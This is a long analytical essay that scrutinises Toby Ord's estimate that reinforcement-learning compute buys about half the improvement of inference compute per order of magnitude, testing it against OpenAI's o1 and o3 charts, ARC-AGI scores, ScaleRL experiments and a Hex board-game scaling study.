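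Nobody outside OpenAI knows the absolute amount of compute. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek-R1's RL compute could be a reasonable baseline for o1's. If the two were about equal, o3's RL would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $10 million, and the first o1 dot on the chart would represent about $1,000 of computing. But Epoch AI warns that o1 is probably larger than R1 and that the two companies' training may differ in efficiency. It concludes only that o3's reasoning training was probably below the scale of the largest training runs, which exceed 10^26 FLOP, but not by many orders of magnitude.

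Epoch AI's other clue is a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. It isn't clear whether he had a particular model in mind.

### How much of the chart is new?

Three of the four orders of magnitude belong to o1, and OpenAI may have plotted some of the same checkpoints from the original panel. Extending the original line by half an order of magnitude at each end would make it run from about 25% to 74%, which is close to what the o1 part of the new chart should look like. If the dots come from the same run, they mostly repeat the evidence Ord is trying to confirm.

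Only the o3 part of the chart is certainly new, and its slope depends on the score at which o1's dots end. Ord doesn't give that score, so the table shows the slope for each of three scores that OpenAI has published or plotted for o1, although these may come from a different year's exam.

| Where o1's stretch ends | o1 slope, points | o3 slope, points | o1 slope, logits | o3 slope, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
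| 66%, the top of the original training panel | 13.3 | 22.0 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| 74.4%, o1's score in the announcement | 16.1 | 13.6 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 79.2%, the December 2024 version of o1 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

So the return on RL could have improved or declined with o3, and in the middle row, which of these happened depends on the choice of scale. Ord's statement that the trend "continued beyond o1" reasonably describes the whole line, but it is much less well supported for o3 alone.

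A jump between two models can also include improvements unrelated to the amount of RL. If Kourabi and Patel are right, a new base model is unlikely to be one of them. But in the launch video, OpenAI credited the new models' progress to continued improvements in RL algorithms as well as to scale, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* mentions a later version of o3 with fresher training data. Better algorithms or fresher data could have raised o3's dots, so a tenfold increase in RL with o1's methods and data might have gained less than the chart suggests.

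A bigger worry is that o3 may have reasoned for longer per answer than o1. In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed an extra order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". If the o3 dots came from answers with ten times as much reasoning, the last stretch of the chart combines the two kinds of scaling that Ord wants to compare.

The arithmetic suggests that OpenAI didn't test the dots that way. On o1's test-time line, measured in logits, ten times as much thinking would raise a score from 74% to about 92%, which is higher than o3's last dot and would leave no gain to attribute to RL. Either the o3 dots were tested with much less than ten times the thinking, or extra thinking helped o3 less than it helped o1. Python probably doesn't explain the height of the dots, since o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 exam when it could run code, ten points above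 the top of the chart.

### Is 30 points typical for inference?

The inference slope for the o3 chart has to come from elsewhere, so it matters whether other tests give a similar one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope is similar, and Ord also cites ARC Prize's chart of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of its puzzles. On that chart, a line connects each model's results at different reasoning settings. Ord added a reference line showing a rise from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase, and judged the models' lines to be roughly as steep.

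*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) allows a rough check. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 rose from 41% at low effort to 53% at medium, and o4-mini, a smaller model, rose from 21% to 42%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the listed cost per task for the same settings rose from $1.22 to $2.52 for o3 and from $0.05 to $0.23 for o4-mini. If costs rose by the same multiples on ARC-AGI-1, the slopes were about 38 points per tenfold increase in cost for o3 and 32 for o4-mini.

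Both slopes are close to Ord's 30, but each comes from only two settings and 100 puzzles. At medium effort, o3 answered only 93 of the puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If o3 had solved those seven at its usual rate, its slope would be about 51.

Inference doesn't always pay this well, as Ord concedes, and OpenAI's own models provide examples:

- On ARC-AGI-1, o1 scored 25%, 31% and 32% at low, medium and high effort, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, so the last increase in effort gained a single point.
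- On ARC-AGI-2, doubling the cost took o3 from 1.9% to 2.9%, which is about one more puzzle out of 120.
- The preview version of o3 rose from 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much compute, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). That is about 5 points per order of magnitude.

The preview's extra compute went into more samples, from 6 per puzzle to 1,024. Its low return matches the 5 points per order of magnitude that o1 gained from majority voting on the AIME. RL, at 15.5 points per order of magnitude, is about three times as effective as voting on that exam, but about half as effective as a longer chain of thought. Ord's ratio is the comparison with a longer chain of thought, so it does not apply to every way of using inference compute.

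Results at the highest settings are harder to interpret. With o3 on high effort, ARC Prize got answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Of those answers, 82% were correct, but o3 tended to return the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. ARC Prize also found that on puzzles o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer. The models' lines on the ARC-AGI-1 chart may therefore leave out the range where more inference compute starts to bring smaller gains.

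Ord has since raised another limit in a forum comment. The context window, which is the most text a model can attend to at once, is a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, the model has to condense its earlier reasoning, and Ord guesses that the inference line would bend to a somewhat lower slope. The usual charts stop before that point.

### How many tokens does ten times the RL save?

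Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for benchmarks other than the AIME. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and attributes the gain to significantly more training compute. But these scores are for finished models or single checkpoints. They aren't plotted against compute and have no accompanying test-time line, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio.

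Ord's substitute is to compare two models' inference curves. Suppose o3's line is 15 points above o1's at every answer length, and both rise by 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Then o3 reaches any given score half an order of magnitude earlier, with about a third of the tokens. In general, if r is the slope ratio, ten times as much RL should cut the tokens needed for a given score by a factor of

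10^r

which is 3.2 when r is one half. Ord measured the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 curves and found a saving of about 3x, equivalent to a ratio of 0.48.

This test compares the models at equal accuracy, so neither the ceiling at 100% nor the choice between points and logits affects it. A small error in measuring the gap also matters little. Savings of 2.5x and 4x correspond to ratios of 0.40 and 0.60, which a reader can calculate without extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

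However, the chart's horizontal axis probably shows estimated cost, while Ord describes it as the number of tokens. Ord credits the chart to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5, but most likely measured one of the o1 and o3 comparisons on OpenAI's launch page for o3. Those comparisons are headed "Cost vs performance", and a presenter in the launch video describes the horizontal axis as estimated inference cost.

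The two models had different prices, which affects this comparison because a lower price per token moves o3's whole line sideways, though it doesn't change the slope. Willison noted at the launch that o3 was a bit cheaper than o1, which cost $60 per million output tokens. If o3's price per token were a third lower, a threefold saving in cost would be only a twofold saving in tokens, and the ratio would fall from 0.48 to 0.30. The size of this correction is uncertain because OpenAI described the costs as estimates and may not have based them on list prices.

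The ARC-AGI-1 scores allow a crude second comparison. o3 scored 16 points higher than o1 at low effort and 22 points higher at medium. If the ratio is one half, ten times as much RL should add about 15 points when answer length stays the same. The low-effort result gives Ord's reading some support, but o3 may have used more or fewer tokens than o1 at the same effort setting.

### GPT-5 can't confirm the rule

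Ord also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. He writes that this "would fit the expected pattern" if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL as o3. The wording is fair, but OpenAI hasn't reported how much RL it used for GPT-5, and a threefold saving is compatible with very different ratios of RL between the two models.

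| RL used for GPT-5, relative to o3 | Slope ratio implied by a 3x saving |
|---|---|
| 3x | 1.00 |
| 5x | 0.68 |
| 10x | 0.48 |
| 30x | 0.32 |
| 100x | 0.24 |

A tenfold increase is plausible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5's total compute was modest because OpenAI concentrated on the training that follows pre-training, and scaled it as far as it could in the time available. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase such training tenfold every four months, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a little under four months after o3. But Epoch AI based its earlier projection of that pace on the jump from o1 to o3, so it would be circular to assume that the jump repeated and then count the result as a second confirmation.

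The saving also varies by task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 performed better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. That is a twofold to fivefold saving, and it would be somewhat larger at equal performance, since GPT-5's scores were higher. Even if we grant the tenfold increase in RL, this range corresponds to ratios from 0.30 to 0.70. Ord's threefold figure is near the middle of the range, but a single figure doesn't show how much the saving varies between tasks.

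### Two measurements that shouldn't match

Epoch AI describes the o3 curve and the comparisons between models as broadly consistent with Ord's ratio, but finds the data too thin for strong conclusions. The consistency is rather odd, because the token comparison measures what RL adds at a given answer length, while the training panel may also include the benefit of answers getting longer during training.

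In the equation from the discussion of answer length, s is what ten times as much RL adds at a fixed length, t is what ten times as much thinking adds, and g is the rate at which answers lengthen as RL compute grows. Dividing the training slope, s + g·t, by the test-time slope gives

slope ratio = s/t + g

The token saving from ten times as much RL is 10^(s/t), which doesn't contain g. So the two methods should give the same answer only if g is close to zero.

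Ord's threefold saving from ten times as much RL implies an s/t of about 0.48. The slope ratio in the o1 panels is 0.49 to 0.55, which leaves only 0.01 to 0.07 for g. With g in that range, o1's answers would have grown by less than 40% over a hundredfold increase in RL. The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew about ninefold over a comparable increase, which gives a g of about 0.47. If o1's answers had grown at that rate, the same panels would imply an s/t of at most 0.08, and ten times as much RL would save a factor of only about 1.2.

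Ord's own work on Claude leads to a similar conflict. Splitting o1's training slope in the proportions he found for the two Sonnet models would give savings of 1.1x to 1.6x, well short of 3x.

The figures can be reconciled if OpenAI tested all the training checkpoints at about the same answer length, or if o1's answers were already near their maximum length at the first dot. In either case, g would be near zero for the chart, the two methods would measure the same thing, and their agreement would be good evidence for Ord's reading.

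It is also possible that the first round of RL mostly teaches a model to use a long chain of thought, as in Ord's Claude comparison, while later rounds improve the reasoning at any given length. The threefold saving from o1 to o3 would then be real, but it would be weak evidence about the slope within o1's original run.

The remaining explanation is that part of o3's saving did not come from using more RL compute, and this seems likely to be at least partly true. In the launch video, a presenter said that OpenAI had optimised the released o3 to reason more cost-efficiently, and that it was less tuned to benchmarks than the version shown in December. Epoch AI points out that developers can train models to reason more concisely and can train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones.

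Such savings can be large. Epoch AI reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Under Ord's rule, RL compute would have had to grow by a factor of about 74 to produce that saving alone. But o4-mini was a small model and GPT-5.2 came from a later generation, so other differences between the models could explain much of the saving.

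If changes like these produced half of o3's threefold saving on a log scale, the RL itself saved only about 1.7x. The fixed-length ratio would then be 0.24, and answers getting longer during training could explain most of the rest of the slope in o1's training panel.

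## Is the slope a property of RL or of one training method?

The o1 and o3 charts came out seven months apart, and both are from OpenAI. If another RL method gives a steeper line, Ord's ratio describes how OpenAI trained its early reasoning models and may not apply to RL in general.

Epoch AI raised this objection in its February 2026 reply to Ord about the inference cost burden. Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote the reply, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Denain accepts that when a model can solve a task at all, extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra RL, but doubts the size of the difference. The charts have few data points and no numbers on their axes, and details that OpenAI never published could change the trend. RL was also a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time, so the company had little reason to make it efficient.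 Denain thinks the slope has probably improved since, largely because developers now have better and more varied tasks to train on.

The charts' age is a more serious problem than their missing numbers. The tick marks are enough to measure a slope, but even a perfect reading would describe a method that OpenAI may have replaced. If better methods had doubled the RL slope and left the inference slope unchanged, the ratio of RL slope to inference slope from Ord's endpoints would rise from 0.55 to 1.1. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would then take about 66 times as much RL compute instead of 4,300 times.

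### The evidence for a steeper slope

Denain's main evidence is a figure in which Khatri and colleagues compare five RL recipes. One is GRPO, DeepSeek's method, which has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Another is ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues assembled from existing techniques. Denain reads ScaleRL's slope as more than twice GRPO's, including when accuracy is plotted on a linear axis and compute on a logarithmic one, as in OpenAI's charts.

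Khatri and colleagues describe each run with a curve that levels off:

accuracy = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute and R0 is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling that accuracy would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. B is the efficiency exponent, and a larger B means the rise happens over fewer orders of magnitude of compute.

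A better method can raise A or B, which makes the line steeper. It can also lower Cmid, which only moves the line to the left, as any constant-factor saving in compute does. So progress in RL since 2024 hasn't necessarily made the line steeper.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Early comparisons used about 3,500 to 4,000 each, later ones 16,000, and the largest run 100,000. Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. Their accuracy figures are therefore much less noisy than scores on a 30-question exam.

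"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" found that training methods differ in their performance ceilings as well as in how quickly they approach them. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling of one early recipe from 52% to 61%. Many other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed the speed.

It isn't clear how much of the gap between ScaleRL and GRPO would apply to o1. Part of the gap arose because the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit before finishing. Methods that worked differed much less. When Khatri and colleagues restored older components to ScaleRL one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling. Restoring an older loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, lowered the steepness B from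 2.01 to 1.77, which is far less than a factor of two.

OpenAI's undisclosed method could have been improved a lot if it resembled the GRPO run, but if OpenAI had already fixed these problems by 2024, o1's line includes the improvement.

### One run, several slopes

Even without a change of method, the slope depends on where a chart begins and ends. On the curve above, the slope at any point, per order of magnitude, is

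2.3 · B · (A − R0) · s · (1 − s)

where s is the share of the total gain that the run has made so far. The product s(1 − s) is largest halfway up and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. They don't give R0, so the table uses an assumed starting value of 24.5%, which makes the total gain 40 points. A different starting value would scale all the slopes by the same factor.

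| GPU-hours | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Points per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 10,000 | 28.5% to 43.0% | 28 |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 43.0% to 58.4% | 32 |
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 58.4% to 63.6% | 10 |
| 100,000 to 300,000 (extrapolated) | 63.6% to 64.4% | 2 |

The slope falls by two thirds between the second row and the third, although the model, method and problems stay the same. That drop is larger than the difference Denain found between two methods. Two developers who charted identical runs, one from 3,000 to 30,000 GPU-hours and the other from 10,000 to 100,000, would report slopes of 30 and 21.

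OpenAI's dots lie on fairly straight lines, so o1 was not going through anything this abrupt. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, o1's slope in logits corresponds to a B of about 0.3. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, B is still below 0.4. At a B of 1.70, going from a tenth to nine tenths of a run's total gain takes 13 times as much compute. At 0.4 it takes tens of thousands of times as much, and at 0.3 more than two million times as much.

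The training method is only one possible reason for this enormous gap. The AIME may contain a wider spread of difficulty than the held-out problems, which would stretch the curve. OpenAI's dots may also come from several runs, each with more compute and a higher ceiling than the last, and a series like that can keep climbing after any single run would have stalled. In either case, neither o1's slope nor ScaleRL's can be a constant of RL.

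### The model and the problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the method fixed and changed the model instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters using GRPO, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their formula uses the error rate:

log(error rate) = −k · log(C) + constant

Ten times as much RL compute divides the error rate by 10^k. The exponent k rose with model size, but only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters. Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed the same kind of curve.

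On this measure, the o1 training panel has a k of about 0.15, meaning that ten times the RL compute removes a bit less than a third of the errors. If OpenAI's models are already in the range where k has nearly stopped rising, Tan and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a larger base model alone wouldn't change k much. Pre-training may still matter in other ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied both pre-training and RL compute and derived a law for how the amount of pre-training changes the RL curve.

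But Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling below 100%, and their best Qwen model reached only about 59% on the held-out problems. That kind of fit can be very misleading. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their largest run, it predicted an eventual accuracy of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

The subject of the test can affect the slope as much as the model does. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, in one run with one method, and fitted a separate curve to each subject. The exponent B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

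A small change to the training problems may be enough to make the line flatten. Cheng and colleagues extended their two runs, one on mathematics alone and one with some coding problems added, from 200 steps to 350, nearly doubling the compute. Up to step 200, a straight line and a saturating curve had fitted almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed close to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened, including on the AIME. This is only one pair of runs, and Khatri and colleagues saw no such penalty when they added code, but it is some evidence against Denain's suggestion that more varied tasks have steepened the slope. Varied tasks may make a model more useful in general without steepening its slope on a mathematics exam.

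Public curves from large commercial models are still hard to compare with o1's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows RL curves for a production model, and accuracy on the training problems rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But the axis shows training steps rather than compute, and Meta penalised the model for long reasoning. On the AIME, Muse Spark first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again. If the length of its answers to the training problems changed in the same way, compute per step also rose, fell and rose again, and no single correction would convert steps to compute.

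### Would better methods change the ratio?

Ord's ratio compares the RL slope with the slope for longer thinking, and Denain's argument concerns only the RL slope. If a new method doubled the RL slope and also produced a model that gained twice as much from longer thinking, the ratio would stay at one half. This is plausible because Ord and Denain agree that RL helps largely by making longer outputs productive.

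The comparison of ScaleRL with GRPO can't settle the question, because Khatri and colleagues don't report how much each trained model gains from extra thinking at test time. In a footnote, Denain gives a reason to think the ratio may be lower than Ord's. Denain notes that Ord mostly considers longer reasoning and leaves out other uses of inference compute, such as generating many answers and keeping the best. Including these could make inference look better still, at least for tasks where a program can pick out the right answer.

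Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL by the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised the share from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. So RL steepened the inference line on this task, raising its average slope over that range from 10 to 14 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts.

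On mathematics, RL usually had the opposite effect. It raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, which makes the line flatter. Repeated attempts are not the same as longer reasoning, so neither result transfers directly to o1's test-time panel. But both show that a developer can't assume the inference slope will stay the same when the training changes, or predict which way it will move.

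Another worry is the size of the experiments, which Denain acknowledges used much less compute than o1 and o3. That is certainly true of the comparison with GRPO, which covers only about 6,000 GPU-hours of stable training on an 8-billion-parameter model, but it is less obviously true of the largest ScaleRL run. That run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and by Khatri and colleagues' count, so did the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, on an older, slower chip. If o1's RL was roughly that size, the largest ScaleRL run is comparable in scale, though the same study ran no rival method for nearly as long.

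### Did o1 start from a low base?

RL compute was tiny when OpenAI began scaling it. Ord emphasises that this low base made tenfold increases cheap, which affects how many a developer can afford but not how much each one improves performance. The low base may also have made the early increases more effective. If pre-training had already taught the model most of the mathematics it needed, a little RL could have quickly taught it to use that knowledge, and later increases would then have helped less.

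Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a tenfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance. Some of the evidence comes from the same OpenAI models. On the AIME and on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. If RL compute rose tenfold both times, each tenfold increase gave roughly the same improvement.

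But OpenAI has given a figure only for the step from o1 to o3. The conclusion depends on Greenblatt's guess that compute increased tenfold from o1-preview to o1, which Greenblatt calls "pretty plausible". If the increase was threefold, the return on this step was about 2.1 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and it halved on the step to o3. If the increase was thirtyfold, the return was 0.7, and it rose on the step to o3.

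OpenAI's charts don't fit the guess very well either. In the original announcement, o1 scored about 30 points higher than o1-preview on the AIME. At the training panel's slope, that gain would take 1.8 orders of magnitude more RL, or about 64 times as much. The increase may have been that large, but it seems at least as likely that the two models differed in more than the amount of RL. In that case, we can't infer from their scores whether returns were fading.

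A commenter on the post objected on different grounds, that the estimate ignores pre-training. If o3's RL compute equaled its pre-training compute, o1-preview's RL was only about 1% of its total, and a hundredfold increase in RL would have only doubled total training compute. The reply was that o1 had received far less RL than was ideal for this kind of task, so most of the gain still came from adding more RL. The person replying conceded that scaling RL may have been an easy win, with lower returns to follow. Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle the disagreement.

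In the discussion of Ord's essay, a commenter suggested that the early slope was too low because developers had increased RL compute faster than their supply of good problems, since compute was cheaper, and their models overfitted. If so, developers should spend more on problems once compute becomes expensive, and the slope should recover. Tan and colleagues provide a partial test. With the total amount of training held fixed, they could repeat each problem up to 25 times without significantly hurting performance, but saw clear overfitting at 100. This suggests that a shortage of problems can hurt, but only if it is fairly large.

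### A 2024 curve in late 2026

The o1 panel is still good evidence that RL steadily improved AIME scores across a hundredfold increase in compute, and that each further gain required multiplying the compute already used. The later studies found the same general pattern over the ranges they measured, whatever curve they fit. Ord's broader point, that improving a model this way soon becomes expensive, doesn't depend on o1's exact slope.

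The slope is a poor guide to RL today. OpenAI measured it using an exam where o3 had little room left to improve by April 2025. Developers have since moved to other tasks, and Meta has penalised long reasoning. On its own tasks, a current method could have a steeper slope than o1's, or a shallower one if it is nearer its ceiling.

Denain's reply gives good reason not to treat one half as a fixed ratio, but the steeper ScaleRL line doesn't give us a new ratio, because we have no inference slope for the same model to compare it with. One half is a reasonable starting guess for RL in late 2026, though the true figure for a particular model could easily be a quarter or one.

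## How far can the comparison be carried?

OpenAI's charts compare RL with inference on a single exam. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord extends the comparison well beyond that exam, estimating that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to match the improvement from one generation to the next of GPT, OpenAI's main series of language models. He calls this an educated guess.

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord takes a 100x increase in training compute to be worth about a 1,000x increase in inference compute. RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so matching one such 100x increase in pre-training would take about 1,000,000x the RL compute. If K is the inference factor that matches 100x pre-training, and r is the RL slope divided by the inference slope, the RL factor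 is K^(1/r). With r at one half, that is K², so if the 1,000 is off by some factor, the RL estimate is off by the square of that factor.

### Where does the factor of 1,000 come from?

Ord cites two sources for it, and neither gives 1,000x as a general rate. The first is about Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The program searches a tree of possible continuations before each move, and the size of that tree can be changed after training. Jones took snapshots of the networks during training, played them against each other to rate their strength, and varied the tree size from 1 position to 512 for some of them.

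On the largest board, every tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength. A hundredfold increase would therefore cut it by a factor of about 15 × 15, or 225. Using 225 in Ord's calculation gives an RL factor of about 50,000, a twentieth of his figure.

A factor of 1,000 is also larger than the range of search sizes Jones tried on any one network. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-curve as search grew, so its gains from more search would eventually run out.

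The second source is a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which covers several ways to trade training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table of how far each trade can go. The last two columns below are added calculations that assume each trade keeps its average rate up to 100x.

| Technique | Span in training, orders of magnitude | Span in inference, orders of magnitude | Inference factor worth 100x training | RL factor at a slope ratio of 0.5 |
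|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 15 | 215 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Pruning (removing parts of the network) | about 1 | about 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 790 | 630,000 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 10,000 | 100 million |

Ord's 1,000x is close to the figure in only one row, repeated sampling with answers that take a lot of effort to check. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain of thought, the technique that o1 relies on. Only the last row spans the two orders of magnitude of training compute that separate one GPT generation from the next. The other trade-offs reach their limits sooner, although Epoch AI notes that developers can often combine techniques to go further.

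Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that saving one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference requires "somewhat more than 1 OOM" (order of magnitude) in the other. Ord had earlier summarised the same two sources as a range, writing in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that 10x inference often helps as much as about 3x to 10x pre-training. At that rate, 100x pre-training is equivalent to anything from 100x to 10,000x inference. The 1,000x in the later essay probably came from the midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale.

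### Jones measured RL, not pre-training

AlphaZero starts from random play and learns only from its own games, so Jones's networks were trained entirely by RL, with no pre-training. Ord uses the result as evidence about pre-training, but it is a direct comparison of RL with test-time compute, and RL gives the larger improvement for the same proportional increase in compute. If ten times the RL has the same effect as 15 times the inference, the slope ratio is about 1.2, more than double the ratio in the o1 charts.

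This doesn't refute Ord's reading of o1. Jones increased training compute partly by using larger networks, whereas the o1 panel presumably shows one model throughout. AlphaZero also learns from the search at every move, which gives it much more information than a single right-or-wrong signal at the end of a long answer would. Still, the result means that RL isn't always the weaker use of compute, and that a board game with no pre-training is an odd basis for an estimate about GPT generations.

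### A check on language models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) offers more relevant evidence. It groups language models by estimated training compute, averages the best scores in each group, and finds how many tokens each group needs to reach 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens for the benchmark, while those trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

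Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,000, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. The 1.4 may be a slip for 14x. In Ord's formula, a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude gives an RL factor of about 400,000, while a gap of 14x gives about 43,000.

The corrected figure is very close to the one for Hex, though some of that agreement must be luck. The models in each group differ in age and design, and the newer ones have had more RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate pre-training. It also counts tokens instead of compute. Larger models usually use more compute per token, so the gap would probably be smaller if measured in FLOP.

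### How wide is the range?

The slope ratio is uncertain as well, and the two uncertainties compound.

| Inference factor worth 100x pre-training | RL factor, ratio 0.4 | RL factor, ratio 0.5 | RL factor, ratio 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Epoch AI's simplified rate) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 225 (Jones) | 760,000 | 51,000 | 8,300 |
| 1,000 (Ord) | 32 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10,000 (top of Ord's earlier range) | 10 billion | 100 million | 4.6 million |

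If we run the calculation at all, about 50,000 is a better central estimate than 1,000,000, because it uses a measured rate that a rough check on language models happens to support. Jacob, the forum commenter who had questioned Ord's explanation of RL's shallow slope, guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, rather than Ord's three times. That would put the RL factor for a GPT-sized gain lower still, between 1,000 and 10,000.

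The table also leaves out the risk of extrapolation. The o1 panel covers two orders of magnitude of RL compute and the o3 chart covers four, but Ord's estimate requires six more. Nobody could measure the gains from those six on the same exam, because o3 had already scored about 88% on it. Ord also doesn't say what a GPT-sized gain would look like on any given test. He combines a rate for other tasks with a slope for competition mathematics, which works only if the rates are roughly the same across tasks.

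Training evidently changes the slope for inference by different amounts on different tasks, at least for two open models that OpenAI released together. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla compared their gains from higher reasoning settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as steeply with the logarithm of tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools to help customers, the smaller model's score rose more steeply. Each slope is based on only two settings, so the exact multiples mean little.

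Most of this doesn't change Ord's practical conclusion. He illustrates the 1,000,000x with Grok 4, a model that xAI trained on 200,000 chips. That increase would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of the same size and using as much electricity as the world does in five years. At 50,000x, the electricity would be three months' worth, and at 8,300x about two weeks' worth. Neither increase is possible in the foreseeable future. The conclusion is in doubt only if better training methods have raised the slope ratio to about 1, in which case the RL factor is simply K. A 225-fold increase would still be enormously expensive, but it would be comparable to the hundredfold increases that developers have already made in pre-training.

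### Can inference stand in for training?

Ord's estimate also assumes that a developer can swap training for inference and get the same model performance. The commenter who argued that RL raises the plateau of the inference curve questioned this in the forum thread, using the example of Grok 4, which had probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as its purely pre-trained version. By Ord's rule, the pre-trained version should perform just as well if it thinks for 100 times as long, which the commenter plainly doubted.

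Ord didn't directly address whether RL can always be traded for inference at the rate given by the slope ratio, but his work on the Claude models gives a reason to doubt it. That work suggests that a model needs RL before it can make good use of a long chain of thought. If so, RL and inference are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. A slope ratio is an exchange rate only over the range where adding either one alone would raise the score.

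In another forum discussion, a forecaster cited results from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about 10 minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. An exchange rate therefore exists for 10-minute tasks, where GPT-5 may even be the more expensive choice, but not for two-hour tasks, which GPT-4o could not complete with any amount of extra thinking. If the two share a pre-trained model, as Kourabi and Patel reported, later training accounts for much of that difference.

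Epoch AI accepts the point in its reply to Ord, saying that RL made many METR tasks possible that no amount of test-time compute could have solved before. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores level off as token use rises in every release period examined, and that models with more training compute score higher at any number of tokens.

This is a more serious problem for the 1,000,000x figure than an error in the middle step. If inference alone can't improve a model by a whole GPT generation, K is undefined and the calculation can't be completed. RL might still be able to match a generation of pre-training, but we couldn't work out how much RL that would take from a comparison that goes through inference.

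### Who pays for the longer answers?

Ord replied that the objection supports his argument. If RL helps mainly by making longer reasoning productive, he argued, it does not avoid a future in which the cost per use rises by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. The commenter found this reasonable but much less contrarian than the essay, which had described RL as nearing its effective limit.

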